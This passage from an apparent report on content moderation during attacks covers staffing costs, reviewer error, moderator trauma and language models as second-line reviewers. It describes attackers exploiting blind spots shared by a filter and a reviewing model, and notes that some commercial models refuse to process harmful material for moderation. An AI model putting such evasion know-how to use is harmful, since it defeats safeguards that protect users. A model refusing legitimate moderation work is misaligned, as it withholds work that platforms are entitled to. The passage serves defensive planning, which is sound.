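*Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions on eight very large platforms, found a strong correlation between automation and faster action. Part of the reason may be that platforms automate the easy cases and leave the slow ones to people.

All these deadlines start when somebody sends an order, a request or a report, or when the company otherwise learns of the content. If nobody notices the posts that the filter misses, a company could meet every deadline during an attack while most of the attacker's posts stayed up.

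### What Ofcom counted and what it left out

When Ofcom published its crisis measures in June 2026, it estimated what they would cost a company.

| Task | Smaller service | Large service |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the protocol | £700–£4,800 | £4,600–£10,900 |
| Train the crisis team for two days | £500–£1,000 | £2,600–£10,100 |
| Set up a police channel in a crisis | Not required | £200–£1,000 |
| Spend a week analysing the response | £1,200–£2,400 | £7,000–£25,000 |
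| Total | £2,400–£8,200 | £14,400–£47,000 |

Google said the estimate for preparing a protocol was arbitrary. Ofcom replied that its assumptions were reasonable and that nobody had provided evidence for better ones. Even if the true figures were three times as high, they would be small for a large platform.

The estimates are low mainly because they leave out the cost of reviewers, whom Ofcom assumes companies already employ in sufficient numbers. Ofcom mentions the ordinary work that moderators put aside as an "opportunity cost" but gives no figure for it. This approach is defensible for assessing a new rule, because Ofcom already tells many services, in its existing codes, to take outside events into account when staffing their moderation. But the estimates are unsuitable for budgeting for an attack, since they exclude what is likely to be the largest cost.

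The same document has figures for a rough estimate. Ofcom puts the cost of employing a content moderator in the UK at £193 to £386 a day, or £43,938 to £87,877 a year. The lower figure is median pay of about £36,000 plus 22% for costs such as employers' National Insurance, and the upper figure is double that. The median comes from an official pay category that also includes database administrators, so it may not be a good guide to what moderators earn.

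At those rates, the 715 extra shifts in the backlog example would cost £138,000 to £276,000, several times Ofcom's total for a large service. The normal team would cost much more, at least £11.7 million a year, because filling 167 shifts every day of the year takes about 267 employees. Doubling that team permanently to prepare for a two-day attack would add at least another £11.7 million a year.

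When a company contracts out moderation, the worker may receive only a small part of what the company pays. In 2021 *The New York Times* reported that Facebook was paying the consultancy Accenture about $500 million a year. Accenture charged $50 an hour or more for a moderator in the US, and starting pay in some cities was $18 an hour. In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling harmful text in Kenya, where the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

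These figures are several years old, and labelling text is a different job from reviewing urgent videos, so they are only a rough guide. At those rates, 715 eight-hour shifts would cost $286,000 in the US and $71,500 in Kenya. The cheaper contract is poor value if the attack is in Danish and the contractor has no Danish speakers, or if people earning $2 an hour leave before they have learned the rules.

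### When is a reserve worth paying for?

A company should hold a reserve if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the yearly chance of an attack that would require it, *L* is the loss the reserve would avert in such an attack, after subtracting the cost of calling it up, and *C* is the yearly cost of keeping it ready.

Suppose a contractor agrees to keep 167 trained reviewers available at a day's notice for 10% of what it would cost to employ them. At Ofcom's lower rate, *C* is about £734,000 a year. If the company expects one serious attack every four years, *p* is 0.25, and the reserve has to avert a loss of at least £2.9 million per attack to break even. Paying the reviewers when they are called up adds about £130,000, which raises the break-even loss to roughly £3.1 million.

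To judge whether that is plausible, the company can estimate how many views the reserve would prevent. Without the reserve, the backlog adds up to 4.2 million item-days (one item-day is one item waiting for one day). With the reserve working from the second day, the total is about 600,000, or 3.6 million fewer. If one waiting item in ten is harmful and visible, and each gets 20 views a day, the reserve prevents 7.2 million views. The reserve is worth having if preventing one view is worth more than about 43p.

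That might be a low price for preventing a view of murder footage and a high one for preventing a view of an advertisement for fake trainers. The break-even price also depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises to about £2 a view if the attack comes once every 20 years instead of every four, or to about £1.70 if good queue ordering would already have prevented three-quarters of those views.

A smaller reserve is better value. Cutting it from 167 reviewers to 83 halves the retainer and keeps 88% of the saving in item-days, though the backlog takes 6.3 days to clear instead of 3.1. The break-even price falls to about 25p a view. The first few extra reviewers help most because the company starts with very little spare capacity, so it makes sense to price a small reserve first.

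Some of these inputs are prices that a company can get from contractors. Nobody knows the yearly chance of a successful attack on a particular filter, and GIFCT's incident count can't be used instead because it covers violent events, which don't necessarily involve filter failures. There is also no agreed price for one view of a killing. The formula assumes that reviewers recognise the harmful items, but the number of views prevented depends on how often they do.

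The company pays for the reserve, but users, victims and their families bear most of the harm. A company that counts only its own lost advertising and likely fines may reasonably decide to hold no reserve. Regulators therefore have reason to ask companies directly about surge capacity instead of assuming they have it.

### What can a small organisation afford?

A hobby forum with two paid staff and six volunteers can't keep 83 contractors on retainer. Staffing even one permanent position around the clock would cost about £211,000 a year at Ofcom's lower rate. Ofcom hopes that outside safety firms will offer affordable crisis plans to small services, but a plan alone doesn't supply reviewers. Redeploying staff doesn't help much either, because the two employees are already doing the work.

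The forum can still prepare by writing a protocol and training one person, which would cost £1,200 to £5,800 by Ofcom's estimates. Another £1,930 would buy ten days of a moderator's time, if a contractor will sell such a small amount. The forum could also use unpaid volunteers in other time zones, but it should train them in advance and let them refuse violent material.

If an attack leaves the forum with 3,000 suspicious posts and each takes a minute to review, the work will take 50 hours. Two employees with six productive hours each and six volunteers giving two hours each provide 24 hours of review a day, so they need about two days, provided no more posts arrive.

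A small organisation gains more from reducing the number of incoming posts than from adding reviewers. It can stop new registrations, hold first posts for approval, or make its forum read-only until the queue is clear. These measures would disrupt millions of people on a large platform, but a small forum's members may tolerate a weekend of restrictions if somebody explains the reason. The organisation can also decide in advance that, during an attack, new members' posts will wait overnight until a moderator is awake.

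## How reliable are people as the fallback?

Reviewers will get some decisions wrong, although staffing calculations count every reviewed item as settled. The error rate depends on the type of content, how rare harmful items are, and what the software has already shown the reviewer.

### How accurate are trained moderators?

Companies rarely publish their moderators' error rates, and researchers don't often get to test professional moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 experienced Snapchat moderators, who each judged 2,400 English-language posts. On posts shown without a software explanation, the most accurate moderator matched the reference labels 92% of the time and the least accurate 73%.

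Nine in ten of these posts broke the rules, because the researchers wanted to imitate a queue of suspicious posts. Someone who answered "violation" every time would have scored about 90%, better than the weakest professional. But the reference labels came from crowd workers, so a moderator who disagreed with them may have been right. Either way, experienced colleagues can differ widely, so an incident commander shouldn't assume that any five reviewers are interchangeable.

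The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, so outsiders can check them. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 labelled posts from 2025. Two of the researchers judged whether each post was harmful, and a third settled disagreements. For the labels that depend mostly on human judgement, the researchers agreed with Bluesky 75.5% of the time.

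| Bluesky label | Posts checked | Researchers also judged the post harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual themes in art | 111 | 95.5% |
| Threat | 111 | 89.2% |
| Intolerance | 111 | 66.7% |
| Rudeness | 112 | 50.9% |

The figure was 90.3% for labels that software mostly applies, but those labels cover material such as pornography, which is easier to recognise than rudeness. The researchers also saw each post in isolation, whereas Bluesky's moderators could probably read the rest of the conversation. Most of the posts labelled as threats, intolerance or rudeness were replies, so some of the disagreements may be the researchers' mistakes.

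Misses were a bigger problem. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled six of these, all with labels that software mostly applies. It had labelled none of the 17 that needed a moderator's judgement, most likely because no moderator ever saw them. Even a company with careful moderators can miss nearly all posts of a certain kind in this way. Because 17 posts is a small sample, the true share of such posts that Bluesky labels could still be as high as 16%.

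### Crowd workers

Crowd workers do small paid tasks through a website, usually after brief instructions, and are an obvious source of extra labour in an emergency. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared their ratings of statements with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, and found signs that they had trouble telling "False" from "Pants on Fire", the most extreme grade. This would matter if a platform removed only statements with the worst grade.

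Calabrese and colleagues cite research showing that non-professionals often change their minds about how toxic a comment is, even without new information. Crowd workers are probably more reliable when answering narrow questions, such as whether two clips show the same event, than when applying a long hate-speech policy.

### On what do people agree?

Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure than accuracy because nobody has to know the right answer. Raw agreement can be misleading, though. If two people each flag 5% of posts at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always because both passed the post. Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa:

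κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both measure agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *HateModerate* (2023), annotators checked whether examples matched written hate-speech guidelines. They agreed about 90% of the time on both hateful and innocent examples, but alpha was only 0.52 for the hateful examples, compared with 0.81 for the innocent ones.

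*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports kappa for several decisions about tweets.

| What the annotators decided | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether a tweet contained adult content | 0.71 |
| Whether hate speech was violent | 0.67 |
| Whether a tweet was hateful, offensive or neutral | 0.50 |
| Whether a tweet was a scam | 0.25 |

Kappa tends to be low for rare categories, which may explain part of the poor result for scams. Another likely reason is that the text of an offer may not show whether the seller exists. A marketplace that loses its fraud filter would need to give reviewers payment records and account histories, because having more people read the listings might add little.

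Training can raise agreement among reviewers, but this doesn't guarantee better decisions, because they may all learn to overlook the same slur. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) argues that training people to label hate speech makes them more consistent but loses meaningful differences in how they interpret it.

### Do people miss things because they are rare?

In an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, people searched simulated baggage images for target objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

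The main cause seems to be a change in how readily people report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. As targets became rarer, people grew much more reluctant to say that one was present, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. False alarms usually fall along with correct finds. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is present.

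Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect between novices and professionals, who in these studies were radiologists and airport security officers. The average effect may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites real-world miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The screeners' figure comes from undercover tests at US airports, where testers tried to get prohibited items through. The rarity of such items was therefore not the only cause of the misses, but the figure is still relevant to content filters because their attackers also try to avoid detection.

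The effect should matter more in audits than in ordinary review. Six in ten of the uploads that Wren held for review were violent, so its moderators expected to find violence. An auditor checking content that the filter has passed may see one harmful item in a thousand. In most of the experiments, 2% to 5% of images contained targets, and few experiments went below 1%, so the size of the effect at 0.1% is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when prevalence dropped further, which suggests that the effect could be larger in audits than in the typical experiment.

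However, the effect was also larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right, and auditors rarely get such feedback. When people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect, because they widen the category as clear examples disappear. An auditor scanning crowded videos for a weapon may therefore miss more as weapons become rare, while one judging insults may start to flag milder ones. An operator should measure both misses and false alarms instead of assuming that people always miss too much.

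### What do reviewer errors do to an audit?

Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. A good reviewer catches 90% of harmful items and clears 99.5% of innocent ones.

| | Harmful items | Innocent items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 500 | about 590 |
| Passed | 10 | about 99,400 | about 99,410 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

About 85% of the items the reviewer flags are harmless, because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If nobody corrected these errors, the audit would report a prevalence of 0.59%, almost six times the true figure.

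An operator that knows the reviewer's error rates can correct the estimate. Call the share of harmful items that the reviewer catches the *sensitivity*, and the share of innocent items that the reviewer clears the *specificity*. Then:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.0059 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.995 − 1), or about 0.1%, which is right.

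The corrected estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity, which is the share of innocent items the reviewer clears. If the operator assumed 99.6%, the corrected estimate would be 0.21%. At 99.4% it would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 19,000 innocent test items.

A remedy that takes less work is to have a second person recheck only the items the first one flagged, which adds 590 decisions instead of 100,000. If the second reviewer is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, 81 harmful items and two or three innocent ones remain flagged, so only about 3% of the remaining flags are wrong. But reviewers' mistakes are not fully independent, because the same confusing posts mislead different people. If the second reviewer repeated half of the first one's wrongful flags, about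 three-quarters of the remaining flags would be wrong. Operators should therefore send flagged items to experienced staff who can see more context.

Rechecking also makes alarms more useful. An audit of 28,500 items can detect a doubling of prevalence from 0.05% to 0.10% only if its labels are nearly perfect. With this reviewer, the number of flagged items would rise from about 155 to 168, which could easily happen by chance.

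None of this recovers harmful items that the first reviewer passed. Reviewers are more likely to miss harmful items during an attack, because the attacker has designed them to look innocent. If a reviewer caught 90% of ordinary harmful items but only 45% of the attacker's, using the 90% figure to correct for misses would give only half the true number of attack items.

According to *QUEST* (2021), Facebook has used a statistical system called CLARA to estimate prevalence and reviewers' error rates from the reviewers' decisions. Such systems can reduce the need for items with known answers, but someone still has to judge what the right answer is. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, a Google paper (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023), lists auditors' subjective judgement among the risks of an audit.

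### Does attention fall over a shift?

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, after which performance changed little. When people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, the decline largely disappeared.

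This finding may apply only partly to moderation. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that such experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas screening images stay on the screen until the expert moves on. A moderator can likewise look at a photograph again, but a two-second assault in a long livestream is more like the double jump that served as the signal in Mackworth's experiment.

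Evidence from medical work is more reassuring. In an English trial of about 1.2 million women, published in 2016, two readers examined each batch of mammograms. In half of the batches, the second reader viewed the images in a different order, so that the two readers would not be tired for the same images. This did not increase the number of cancers they found. But reading a batch takes far less time than an eight-hour shift of watching violent videos, so the trial doesn't show that long shifts are safe.

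An operator can check its own reviewers by comparing their accuracy on test items in the first and last hours of a shift. Until it has that evidence, regular breaks and changes of task are sensible precautions, particularly for people monitoring live video.

### When the software has already given an answer

People often give too much weight to a machine's suggestion. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to events on their instruments. Without an automated aid, they responded correctly to 97% of the events. With an aid that was usually reliable, they responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag.

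Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an automated system's mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms and told them the suggestions came from AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

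The Snapchat moderators resisted wrong suggestions better. In part of their test, Calabrese and colleagues attached explanations of how each post supposedly broke the rules, some of them deliberately wrong. One post in ten broke no rules. The explanations had no significant effect on the moderators' accuracy, even on those posts. The researchers contrast this with an earlier study in which wrong explanations changed crowd workers' minds.

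Professional training may explain the difference, but the moderators also paid little attention to some of the explanations. When the software just quoted the general rule, 80% looked at the explanation only when in doubt and another 12% ignored it. They paid more attention when the software highlighted the relevant words.

More importantly, the experiment didn't test the mistake an attack causes. Every explanation described the post as harmful, whereas a defeated filter labels a harmful post as probably innocent. The aircraft experiment is closer to that situation, although flying a simulator is a very different task. Companies can reduce the risk by hiding the filter's score until auditors have made a decision. Reviewers in an urgent queue may still need to see which frames the software marked, but they don't need its confidence score.

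### How much harm does the work do?

Moderators see material that most people never encounter. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, listed child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse among the things she saw (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

The most careful clinical evidence is *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 moderators recruited through a drive aimed at contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48.5% above its cut-off for depression. The moderators reported an average of 13 unwanted memories of the material in the previous two weeks.

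The researchers also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 technology workers who didn't expect to see distressing material. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's PTSD cut-off, but trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one, so a high score should not be read as a diagnosis. Even so, interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as considerably more severe than the comparison group's, and the moderators were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. These comparisons are imprecise because the study included only 19 moderators.

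The evidence is mixed on whether more exposure causes more harm. In the international group, the number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing material did not predict the severity of PTSD or depression. Distress about unwanted memories did predict it, and a worse workplace culture was associated with more depression. However, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company and found more psychological distress and secondary trauma among those who saw distressing material daily than among those who saw it weekly, monthly or less often.

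The two results may be compatible, since Gauthier and colleagues measured hours per day and Spence and DeMarco measured how often exposure happened. Neither comparison proves cause and effect, partly because people who struggle with the work may leave before a survey reaches them.

A surge can quickly change both hours and frequency. At Wren, five moderators cleared 200 held uploads an hour, about 120 of them violent. Each moderator saw about 24 violent clips an hour, or 144 in a shift with six productive hours. A moderator reassigned from spam would go from seeing almost no violence to seeing it all day. Neither study followed moderators through such a surge, so its effect is unknown, but it would be reckless to assume a brief one is harmless.

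Moderators have also taken companies to court. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims covering more than 10,000 US moderators, with at least $1,000 for each and more for those with a diagnosis. It also agreed to provide tools such as black-and-white viewing. YouTube agreed to settle for $4.3 million in 2022. In early 2024 a Spanish court ruled that a moderator's psychological illness was work-related. Later that year a Kenyan appeal court allowed former Facebook moderators to sue Meta in Kenya. In reports filed in their case, a doctor diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of them.

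A settlement isn't a finding that the company caused the harm, and medical reports for one side in a lawsuit don't show how common PTSD is among moderators generally. But a company that saves money by denying its emergency reviewers breaks and counselling may face legal costs later. Job cuts make harm harder to avoid because each remaining moderator has to review more of the worst material. TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and Elton reports that dismissed workers are fighting back.

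### Which protections work?

The evidence for blurring and greyscale is mixed. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier trial in which real moderators worked normally for two weeks, then with modified images for two. Greyscale improved positive mood among 76 moderators, while blurring reduced it among 37, who found the blurring frustrating. Neither changed negative mood. All the moderators knew when the images had changed, so their expectations may explain some of the effect.

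Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 online workers to see normal, blurred or grey images. Neither blurring nor greying the images reduced anxiety, bad mood or unwanted memories. In a second study, they let 365 people choose which version to see, and again found no benefit. Few of the participants had moderated content before, and none could adjust the blur for each image. In another experiment they summarise, people who could adjust the blur with a slider were in a better mood than people who saw unblurred images.

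Blurring images or making them grey hardly changed people's accuracy. On 14 images that clearly broke the rules, people in the randomised trial gave an average of 13.56 correct answers with normal images, 13.45 with blurred ones and 13.43 with grey ones. But the test was easy, and the researchers had excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong. The test gives little evidence of how well people would spot a small weapon or read a blurred caption. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) found that blurring reduced negative feelings by about 26% but made images much harder to interpret.

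A reasonable compromise is to let reviewers start with a grey or blurred image and reveal the detail they need. The company should then test their accuracy on difficult items, because if hiding detail causes mistakes, someone may have to watch the same clip again.

The case for rotation and exposure limits is less direct. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure, although hours did not predict severity in their international group. Mackworth found that rest periods helped attention, but he did not test whether they protect against trauma. Limits also require more trained reviewers. Cutting each reviewer's time on violent clips from six hours to three doubles the number needed, and using untrained people to fill the gap could reduce accuracy.

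Fingerprint matching avoids that trade-off for exact copies, which is a good reason to set it up before calling more reviewers in.

Support services may help too. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, people who used these services reported less secondary trauma but not significantly less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality had worse results on every measure, so managers should not be able to see who has asked for help.

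### Protecting the queue and checking the reviewers

Attackers can also burden human reviewers directly by flooding the queue with material or false reports. The first defence is to group reports by item. If 5,000 reports concern 50 clips, reviewing each report separately would take 125 hours at Wren's pace of 40 an hour, but reviewing each clip once would take an hour and a quarter.

Inserting items with known answers into the queue shows whether reviewers are still accurate when it is long. A single reviewer's score is imprecise. Someone who catches 45 of 50 inserted harmful items has a measured catch rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. Pooling results across a team gives a more precise estimate. The inserted items should include recent examples from the attack as well as older test items, and they should be no more disturbing than the test requires.

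Inserting items doesn't necessarily make people better at finding rare ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve detection over having two people screen the images. Only one of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory increased detection. It gave people short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, between longer periods when targets were rare. It also increased false alarms, so someone will need to recheck the items an auditor flags after warming up this way.

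**Double review** can recover misses if two people judge the same item separately. If each catches 70% of harmful items and their misses are independent, together they will catch 91%. This doubles the work, so most companies can do it only for selected items. *Venire* (2024) tested a system that uses machine learning to identify cases where moderators are likely to disagree and send them to a panel. Its results suggest that this can make decisions more consistent and expose disagreements that a single decision would hide. During an attack, the company should also double-review a random sample, because reviewers may all agree on the wrong answer about new content.

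**Limits on unreliable reporters** save time without closing the reporting system. One simple method estimates the chance that a report is correct from the reporter's past record:

chance correct = (upheld reports + 1) ÷ (all past reports + 5)

A new user starts with a score of 20%. Someone with 40 upheld reports out of 50 scores 75%, and someone with 2 out of 100 scores 3%. The numbers added to the top and bottom of the fraction are a policy choice, and they keep one lucky or unlucky report from deciding a reporter's score.

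If someone frequently submits obviously unfounded notices, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to issue a warning and then stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable period. A low reporter score alone should not lead to suspension, because a reporter's record depends on the moderators who judged the reports. On Bluesky, outside researchers disagreed with nearly half of the rudeness labels they checked, so a user who reports rude posts could easily get an undeserved bad record. Reports of an immediate threat to life should go to a person regardless of the reporter's score.

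## Can other automated systems take the place of human reviewers?

A language model can review posts all night without breaks or counselling, and a company can add capacity by renting more computing power instead of recruiting people. Meta already uses language models to check what a first filter has passed or referred. Whether they can replace people during an attack depends mostly on how much of the content that fooled the first filter would also fool them.

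### How a language model reviews a clip

A conventional filter learns from labelled examples and produces a score, while a language model can work from written instructions. If Wren's filter refers a clip to a language model, software prepares the title and description, a transcript of any speech and a set of still frames, although some models can process the video itself. The software adds the relevant rule and a question, such as whether the clip shows a real assault. The model returns an answer, perhaps with a reason and a level of confidence, and Wren's software publishes the clip, removes it or sends it to a person.

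*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) divided each policy into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and flagged the video if the model answered yes to any of them. Narrow questions are easier to check than a whole policy, but each one adds another chance of wrongly flagging a video. If a policy has ten questions and the model wrongly answers yes to each one for 1% of innocent videos, it could flag almost 10% of them.

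Written instructions are quick to change. When moderators find a new kind of violent clip, a policy specialist can describe it in a sentence, and the model can start applying it within minutes. Somebody still has to test the new wording first, because a sentence meant to flag beatings may also flag boxing matches.

Some commercial models refuse to process harmful material. To prevent this, Levi and colleagues turned off the models' safety settings where they could. A company that plans to send murder footage to an outside model should first check whether the model will process it.

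### Which items go to a person?

Companies usually divide the work between automated systems and human reviewers according to the system's confidence and the stakes. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta uses language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models classify them with high confidence as breaking no rule. This leaves moderators with the posts that are more likely to break a rule. But if a model wrongly clears a harmful post, the post stays up and no moderator sees it.

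Meta also routes by stakes. People make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and they decide when to inform the police.

Wren could combine the two methods like this:

| Item | Model's answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary referral | Confident that it is innocent | Wren publishes it, and people check one in 20 |
| Ordinary referral | Confident that it breaks a rule | Wren removes it, and people check one in 20 |
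| Ordinary referral | Unsure | A moderator decides |
| Possible threat to life, news footage or account closure | Any | A moderator decides |
| Resembles content from a current attack | Any | A moderator decides until tests show that the model recognises it |

Suppose that 300 of Wren's 4,000 daily referrals are high-stakes, and that the model is confident about 2,800 of the rest and unsure about 900. Moderators then decide 1,200 referrals and check 140 of the model's decisions each day, which takes about 34 hours instead of 100. If the model is wrong about 2% of the items it is confident about, it makes 56 mistakes a day, and moderators catch about three of them. Three a day is enough to estimate the error rate over a few weeks but too few to reveal a small attack quickly.

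The model's confidence scores also need checking. About 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence should be correct. An attack can make the scores unreliable, because a clip that fools the model may well get a wrong answer with high confidence. Sending only low-confidence clips to moderators would then keep the attacker's clips from them, which is why the last row of the table does not use the model's answer.

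### How do models compare with people?

Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid placing ads beside unsuitable videos. They tested six models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, of which 823 were risky for advertisers. The videos covered drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content.

In the results table, recall is the share of risky videos that a reviewer flagged. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1.

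| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 84% | 98% | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 86% | 96% | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 85% | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 87% | 86% | 0.86 | $459 |

Human reviewers cost about 65 cents a video, and the cheaper of the two best models cost about two cents. The humans were more accurate overall, but the comparison favoured them. Professional reviewers at the same company had labelled the videos, and a senior colleague calculated the human score by checking a sample of their work. The models are also old now, so the accuracy gap may well have narrowed or closed.

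GPT-4o flagged only 64% of the risky videos in the category of death, injury and military conflict, while Gemini-2.0-Flash flagged 95% and people 96%. The overall scores don't show this gap, which a company facing a wave of violent clips would need to know about.

The low price makes it possible to check everything the first filter passed, which people can't do. At the price of Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, checking all of Wren's 200,000 daily uploads would cost about $3,700 a day, compared with about $130,000 for human reviewers. Checking TikTok's 460 million would cost around $8.5 million a day.

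Acting on the answers would cost much more. The published precision and recall imply that this model flagged about 17% of the innocent videos in the test, while people flagged about 2%. At 17%, Wren's moderators would have to recheck more than 34,000 innocent clips a day, which would take about 860 hours. The innocent videos in the test probably resembled risky ones more than ordinary uploads do, so the real workload should be smaller. Even so, a company would do better to start by using the model on a narrow group, such as clips from new accounts that are gaining viewers unusually fast.

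Newer comparisons favour the models. Meta (2026) reported in March that its more advanced systems had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. This wider coverage could be the biggest benefit for a platform with three Estonian-speaking moderators.

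By November, Meta's systems were making 13% fewer mistakes than people in its tests, on average, and finding 10% more violations. Both figures are relative, so if reviewers made 100 mistakes on a batch of posts, the models would make 87, and if reviewers found 700 of 1,000 violations, the models would find 770. These improvements are averages over Meta's tests, though, and a planner needs to know how the systems perform on content that has already got past a filter.

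### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose that a filter and a second-line reviewer each miss 10% of harmful posts. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their mistakes are correlated, the share that both miss is:

joint miss rate = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the miss rate of each reviewer and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. With *m* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. Out of 10,000 harmful posts, 550 get past both reviewers, compared with 100 if their mistakes were independent.

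A correlation like this can come from a single shared weakness. Suppose one harmful post in 20 is of a kind that both systems always miss, and each system independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each system then misses 10% of all harmful posts, and 5.3% of all harmful posts are missed by both, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

On ordinary content, the second system catches nearly half of what the first one missed. But an attacker who discovers the weakness they share will post only content that exploits it, and both systems will miss all of it. A correlation between their errors measured on ordinary posts can therefore badly understate how often they will fail together during an attack.

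There is some evidence that separate models share weaknesses. Levi and colleagues published five examples of disagreements between models and people, and in two of them all six models, from three developers, were wrong. The models flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and they failed to recognise a story told by someone in a furry costume as children's content. The researchers chose the five examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often models make the same mistake, and nobody was trying to fool the models.

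Broader research also suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that images altered to fool one neural network often fooled separately trained networks. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors, even when different companies had made them. These results come from image recognition and general question-answering, so the correlation on harmful posts could be higher or lower.

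People and models may make a better pair. In another of Levi and colleagues' examples, a reviewer failed to flag a clip about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, but all six models got it right. Still, people and models are not fully independent either. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, so a model could learn to overlook what they overlooked.

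An operator can measure the overlap by giving the second model harmful clips that got past the filter in earlier attacks and counting how many it catches. If the model catches 60 of 200, its catch rate on such material is about 30%, however well it does on ordinary posts.

A shared weakness can also distort prevalence figures, as with Pinterest's labelling model. Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The fall may be entirely real, but Meta had said it would also use AI to help measure prevalence, so the estimate would omit any nudity the models missed in both tasks.

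### What happened when the moderators went home?

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the large platforms sent most of their moderators home and relied more on software. This was almost the reverse of the situation Comiter planned for, since nobody had defeated the filters, but it showed what the moderators had been contributing.

Before the pandemic, reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Without enough reviewers, the company could either remove only what the remaining staff had time to check or let the software remove more by itself. It chose the second option and deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

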